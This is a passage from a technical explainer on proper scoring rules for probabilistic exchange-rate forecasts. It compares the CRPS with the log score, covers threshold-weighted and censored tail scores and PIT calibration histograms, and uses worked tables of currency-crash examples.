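Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, prove that the CRPS penalises doubling the spread more than halving it for every shape of distribution. The excess CRPS is the integral of $(F - G)^2$, which stays the same if the forecast $F$ and the truth $G$ are swapped. Forecasting a spread of 2 when the truth is 1 therefore gets the same penalty as forecasting 1 when the truth is 2. The second case is the same as forecasting 0.5 when the truth is 1, with the axis stretched by a factor of two, which doubles the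 penalty. The CRPS therefore always penalises doubling the spread exactly twice as much as halving it. The log score has no such general rule. It penalises a halved normal spread more than a doubled one, but it penalises the two errors equally for the Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails.

These asymmetries can change rankings. Buchweitz and colleagues compared the CRPS with the log score on forecasts from the Covid-19 Forecast Hub and from a retail-sales competition. Forecasters with relatively wide distributions generally ranked at least as high under the log score as under the CRPS, while those with narrow distributions generally ranked at least as high under the CRPS. A researcher who picks an exchange-rate model by its CRPS may therefore choose one whose forecast distributions are slightly too narrow.

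The log score also gives the spread more weight relative to the centre than the CRPS does. For small errors, a centre that is off by δ worsens both scores by about $\delta^2/2s^2$ (as a fraction of the CRPS, and in log points). A relative spread error of ε worsens the CRPS by a fraction of about $\varepsilon^2/4$, but the log score by about $\varepsilon^2$ log points. A spread that is 20% too wide is as bad as a centre that is off by 0.13 standard deviations under the CRPS, and by 0.24 under the log score. This is one reason the CRPS agreed with RMSE so much more often than the log score did in Fan and colleagues' study of the pound.

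### A currency crash under both scores

Suppose a currency with a monthly standard deviation of 2.5% falls by 15%, or six standard deviations. The table compares three forecasts centred on zero. The second is a Student t distribution with four degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation as the first.

| Forecast | Probability of a fall of 15% or more | CRPS | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
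| Normal, standard deviation 2.5% | 1 in 1 billion | 13.59 | −19.8 |
| Student t, standard deviation 2.5% | 1 in 1,900 | 13.70 | −8.9 |
| Normal, standard deviation 5% | 1 in 740 | 12.18 | −7.0 |

The log scores of the first two forecasts differ by 11 points. The CRPS is slightly better for the first, the normal forecast, even though it treated the crash as practically impossible. The outcome is so far away that the average distance from a draw to the outcome is about 15 for both forecasts. The CRPS then subtracts half the average distance between two draws, which is 1.41 for the normal and 1.30 for the Student t, because the Student t has more of its probability near the centre.

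Squaring probabilities causes this insensitivity. If the true chance of falling below some threshold is one in 1,000, a forecast of one in a million has an expected Brier score only 0.000001 worse than the correct forecast's. The CRPS adds up these differences along the axis, and they remain tiny. A couple of months like this one could produce most of the 26.7-point log-score loss of the linear oil-price model, whose CRPS was better than the random walk's.

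In each ordinary month, the wider normal forecast does worse than the narrower one by 0.32 log points or 0.23 points of CRPS. In the crash it does better by 12.8 log points, which offsets the losses of 40 ordinary months, but by only 1.41 points of CRPS, which offsets six. Someone choosing by the CRPS would therefore accept the doubled spread only if such crashes happened at least about twice a year.

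### Is robustness a virtue?

*Stochastic Volatility-in-mean VARs with Time-Varying Skewness* (2025), a macroeconomic forecasting study that reports both the CRPS and the log score, gives the two usual arguments for the CRPS, that it gives credit for near misses and is less sensitive to extreme outcomes. Some statisticians consider the log score's disregard for near misses a strength, since it evaluates forecasters only on what happened.

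The CRPS also has a practical advantage over the log score, because a researcher can calculate it directly from 4,000 simulated changes, while the log score needs a density. If the researcher builds that density from a histogram, an outcome beyond the largest draw gets a density of zero and a log score of minus infinity. Smoothing the draws avoids this, but the score then depends on how the researcher smooths them.

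Repeated values can let forecasters inflate the log score. Gneiting and Raftery describe a 2005 forecasting competition in which entrants could improve their log scores by placing artificially high densities on the exact values the data could take. Hourly exchange rates that repeat the last price all weekend would allow the same trick, because a forecaster could raise the log score almost without limit by putting a very narrow spike at zero change.

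For someone who has to survive a currency crisis, the extreme months matter most, so a score that gives them little weight is a poor guide. Wu and Griffin use the CRPS as a robust check on overall accuracy, but point out that the cost of a bad forecast is often concentrated in one region of the distribution, such as large exchange-rate moves.

The log score's sensitivity to outliers also depends on the forecast. Bolin and Wallin show that for a normal forecast, the log score's penalty grows with the square of the miss, while the CRPS grows in proportion to the miss. For a Laplace forecast, which has heavier tails, both grow in proportion. For a Student t forecast, the log score's penalty grows even more slowly. If the fall in the example were 30% instead of 15%, the first forecast would lose another 54 log points and the Student t only 3.4, while the CRPS of both would rise by 15. The log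 score is harsh mainly on thin-tailed forecasts of fat-tailed data.

### Scoring only the crashes

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) show in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that the obvious remedy, calculating the usual score only for months with large moves, rewards bad forecasts. In their simulation, the outcome has an overall standard deviation of 1, and a third of its variance is predictable. One forecaster knows the predictable part and gives the correct distribution. Another always gives the overall distribution. An "extremist" knows the predictable part but adds 2.5 to the centre of every forecast.

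| Forecaster | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, largest 5% of outcomes only | Threshold-weighted CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Overall distribution | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist has by far the worst score over all outcomes but the best on the largest 5%. If only months with falls of more than 5% are scored, a forecaster gets the best expected score by putting all probability on such falls. More generally, multiplying a proper score by a weight $w(y)$ that depends on the outcome makes it improper, because the forecast with the best expected score is then proportional to $w(y)$ times the true density. Lerch and colleagues find that the problem is worst when outcomes are hard to predict, as exchange rates usually are.

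Researchers can safely score a subset of months if they choose it using only what forecasters knew beforehand. For example, they can choose months in which forecast volatility was high, but not months in which the currency turned out to crash.

### Weights on thresholds and quantiles

The threshold-weighted CRPS in the last column of the table avoids the dilemma. Gneiting and Ranjan proposed it in 2011. It puts the weight on the thresholds in the CRPS integral:

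$$\text{twCRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} w(u)\left(F(u) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le u\}\right)^2 du.$$

Someone worried about falls of more than 5% would set $w(u) = 1$ for thresholds at or below −5% and 0 elsewhere. Months with no crash still count, because a forecast that gave a high probability to a crash that never came is penalised at these thresholds. The score stays proper because each threshold's Brier score is proper and the weights do not depend on the outcome.

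The skewed currency used earlier, which has a one-in-twenty chance of a crash averaging −9.5%, shows the effect. One forecaster used a normal distribution with the correct mean and standard deviation, and the other used a distribution that covered only months without a crash.

| Forecast | CRPS | Threshold-weighted CRPS, −5% and below | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, centre 0%, spread 2.96% | 1.54 | 0.223 | −2.50 |
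| Normal, centre +0.5%, spread 2% | 1.52 | 0.227 | −2.74 |

The weighting reverses the CRPS ranking, so the forecaster who allowed for crashes comes first, as under the log score. The margin is still small because the threshold-weighted score, like the CRPS, squares gaps between probabilities. In the month of the 15% fall, the three forecasts in the crash table score 9.96, 9.90 and 9.21, where 10 is the worst possible score.

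A quantile-weighted CRPS instead weights the levels in the average of pinball losses:

$$2\int_0^1 v(\tau)\,L_\tau(q_\tau, y)\,d\tau.$$

A quantile weight such as $v(\tau) = (1 - \tau)^2$ emphasises the lower tail. A fixed threshold of −5% is an extreme move in a calm month and an ordinary one in a turbulent month, whereas the 5% quantile changes with each forecast. Individual quantiles can also separate forecasts more clearly than the threshold-weighted score. In the crash month, the pinball loss of the 1% quantile is 9.1 for the normal forecast, 8.3 for the Student t and 3.3 for the wider normal.

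The main difficulty with tail scores is a lack of data. If monthly changes are normal with a standard deviation of 2.5%, a sample of 200 months contains about five falls of more than 5%. *Density Forecasts and the Leverage Effect* (Catania and Nonejad, 2016) uses the weighted CRPS on daily returns of the Dow Jones stock index, with 29,921 out-of-sample days from 1905 to 2016. No floating exchange rate has a comparable history, so a currency study of the tails would need daily data or many currencies.

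### Censored likelihood and interval scores

The log score also needs care when a researcher wants to concentrate on one region. Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk (2011), in *Likelihood-based scoring rules for comparing density forecasts in tails*, point out that earlier weighted versions favoured forecasts that simply put more probability in the region. They proposed two alternatives. For falls below a threshold $r$, the censored likelihood score is

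$$\text{CSL}(F, y) = \begin{cases} \ln f(y) & \text{if } y \le r \\ \ln\left(1 - F(r)\right) & \text{if } y > r. \end{cases}$$

If the outcome is in the tail, the score is the ordinary log score. Otherwise, it depends only on the probability the forecast gave to an outcome outside the tail. With $r$ at −5%, the three forecasts in the crash table get their ordinary log scores in the crash month. In any month without a large fall, they score −0.023, −0.024 and −0.173. The Student t therefore scores almost the same as the normal forecast in those months, while the wider normal scores 0.15 lower.

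The other alternative, the conditional likelihood score, uses the forecast density divided by the tail's total probability when the outcome falls in the tail, and is zero in all other months. It depends on the shape of the forecast's tail but not on the tail's total probability, so it doesn't penalize a forecaster who predicts five times too many crashes.

*Localizing strictly proper scoring rules* generalises the censored approach. The general method merges the probability outside the region of interest, then applies an ordinary proper score to the result. The censored likelihood score and the threshold-weighted CRPS are both special cases.

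Researchers disagree about whether weighted scores help to identify the better model. Lerch and colleagues simulated normal data and compared the correct normal forecast with a Student t that had the same variance. Diebold–Mariano tests with the ordinary log score did at least as well as those with tail-weighted scores, and much better when the threshold was far out in the tail. They explain this by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which implies that when one of two forecasts is the truth, the most powerful test uses the ratio of their densities over all the data. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) replies that an unweighted score can count against a useful forecast that is good in the region that matters but poor elsewhere. This argument seems more relevant to a risk manager comparing two imperfect exchange-rate models.

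When one forecast is clearly better, the choice of score matters less. *Tail-Aware Density Forecasting of Locally Explosive Time Series* (2026) tests a neural network on simulated series with bubbles and crashes, using scores including the CRPS, the log score, quantile scores, the threshold-weighted CRPS and the censored likelihood. The network scores best in 294 of 300 comparisons.

The interval score introduced earlier suits a forecast that gives only a range, but the level of the interval determines how much of the tail it covers. For the 15% fall, the normal forecast's 90% interval scores 226 and the Student t's scores 232, because the Student t's interval is narrower. With 98% intervals, the normal scores 930 and the Student t scores 851, so the Student t has the better score.

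### Checking calibration

An average score does not show what is wrong with a forecast. A calibration check can, using the probability that each forecast gave to a change at or below the one that occurred:

$$u_t = F_t(y_t).$$

Statisticians call this value the probability integral transform, or PIT. In the running EUR/USD forecast, a rise of 3% has a PIT of 0.885. As in Sarno and Valente's test, the values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a histogram with ten bars should be roughly flat. One-month-ahead values should also be independent.

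The table gives the expected shares of outcomes when the true changes are normal and the forecast is wrong in a known way.

| Forecast | Bottom tenth | Middle two tenths | Top tenth | Shape of histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10% | 20% | 10% | Flat |
| Spread doubled | 0.5% | 39% | 0.5% | Hump |
| Spread halved | 26% | 10% | 26% | U |
| Centre too high by 0.3 standard deviations | 16% | 19% | 6% | Tilted to the left |

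A hump in the histogram of probability integral transforms means that too few outcomes fall in the forecast's tails, so the forecast is too wide. A U shape means that too many do, so the forecast is too narrow. With 200 months and ten bars, each bar should contain 20 outcomes on average, but counts from about 12 to 28 are consistent with a correct forecast.

Wu and Griffin show that a forecast's expected log-score loss, compared with the true distribution, equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two distributions) of its PIT values from a uniform distribution. The hump-shaped histogram in the table therefore corresponds to an expected loss of 0.32 log points a month, and the U-shaped one to 0.81. Recalibrating the forecast can recover at most this loss.

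Wu and Griffin also explain why combined forecasts tend to produce humps. The variance of a weighted average of distributions is the weighted average of their variances plus the variance of their centres, so the combination can be too wide even when each forecast is calibrated. For example, if two normal forecasts have standard deviations of 2.5% and centres of −1% and +1%, their equal-weighted average has a standard deviation of 2.69%.

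A flat histogram does not prove that a forecast is good. In the earlier example, where half of all months have a standard deviation of 1% and half 4%, a forecaster who always issued the mixture and one who knew which kind of month was coming would both have flat histograms, but the first would have an 8% higher CRPS. If calm and turbulent months were plotted separately, the first forecaster's histogram would be hump-shaped for calm months and U-shaped for turbulent ones, while the second's would stay flat for both.

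Scores and calibration tests can also rank models differently. In *Financial density forecasts*, a model with frequent small moves and rare large jumps, fitted to option prices, had the best log score and the lowest errors for stock index futures, but a GARCH-type model was the most consistent on the PIT tests. The study uses both scores and PIT tests because PIT tests don't measure the size of a forecast's errors.

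### Equal scores, different failures

Three forecasts can have the same expected CRPS and fail in different ways. Suppose again that monthly changes in EUR/USD are normal with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2.5%. Each forecast below has an expected CRPS of 1.52, which is 8% above the best possible. The last column gives how often the euro's monthly change exceeds the forecast's 95th percentile, which would happen one month in twenty if the forecast were correct.

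| Forecast | RMSE | Log-score loss per month | Outcomes in bottom and top tenths, of 200 | One-in-twenty rise happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre 0%, spread 1.25% | 2.50 | 0.81 | 52 and 52 | 1 month in 5 |
| Centre 0%, spread 4.16% | 2.50 | 0.19 | 3 and 3 | 1 month in 320 |
| Centre −1.01%, spread 2.5% | 2.70 | 0.08 | 9 and 38 | 1 month in 9 |

The American importer who owes 10 million euros should set aside 460,000 dollars, but would set aside about 230,000 using the first forecast and 780,000 using the second. The first forecast would leave the importer short in one month out of five, and the second would tie up money unnecessarily. Only the third forecast's fault shows up in the RMSE, and that forecast has the best log score of the three. The PIT histogram shows all three problems.

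### Currencies with different volatility

The CRPS gives extra weight to volatile currencies, as it does to turbulent months. If a forecast has twice the correct spread, the expected CRPS rises by 0.27 points for a currency with a standard deviation of 3%, and by 0.05 points for a managed currency with one of 0.5%. The log score worsens by 0.32 points in both cases. Bolin and Wallin call scores like the log score locally scale invariant, because small errors of the same relative size worsen them equally at every scale.

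Their scaled CRPS has the same property. With the sign reversed so that lower is better, it is

$$\frac{E|X - y|}{E|X - X'|} + \frac{1}{2}\ln E|X - X'|.$$

The scaled CRPS uses the same two averages as the CRPS, so a researcher can calculate it from the same draws. It is proper, unlike the average of monthly ratios to a benchmark. It penalizes a halved spread (0.23) more than a doubled one (0.14), whereas the CRPS does the reverse. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) extends the idea to scores for the tails.

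The scaled CRPS or the log score is the better choice for a researcher who pools currencies to find the model that describes them best. The ordinary CRPS still suits someone with a fixed sum in each currency. Bolin and Wallin give a similar example from public health, where counting every county equally would give too much weight to people in small counties.

### Choosing a measure

A company that needs only the expected cost of a foreign bill, or an economist testing whether interest rates predict the mean change, should use RMSE. The CRPS also depends on the forecast's spread, which neither of them uses.

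A forecaster who publishes a range should use the interval score at the published level and report how often outcomes fell inside the range. Coverage alone is not enough, because intervals that are too wide can easily contain most outcomes. For a full distribution with no particular use in mind, the CRPS is a reasonable main measure, reported with the log score and a PIT histogram. If the log score gets much worse while the CRPS barely changes, that is a reason to check the tails of the forecast.

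The measure used to score tail-risk forecasts should match the decision they inform. A bank that holds capital against the worst 1% of months can use the pinball loss at that quantile. A bank concerned with the probability and size of falls beyond a set limit can use the censored likelihood score, provided it fixes the limit before it knows the scores. Many users fear moves in only one direction, as the importer fears a rise in the euro. Iacopini, Ravazzolo and Rossini (2023), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Evaluating Density Forecasts with Asymmetric Loss Functions*, propose a variant of the CRPS for such cases.

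Trading is the hardest use to judge by a statistical score. A better forecast of the spread of possible exchange rates helps a currency trader to size positions but gives no reason to take one. Returns after costs are a better test for the trader, since the better density forecasts in Abbate and Marcellino's exercise added at most 0.15 points a year to returns before costs. An options trader has more use for the whole density and can choose a threshold-weighted CRPS that emphasizes the exchange rates at which the options pay out.
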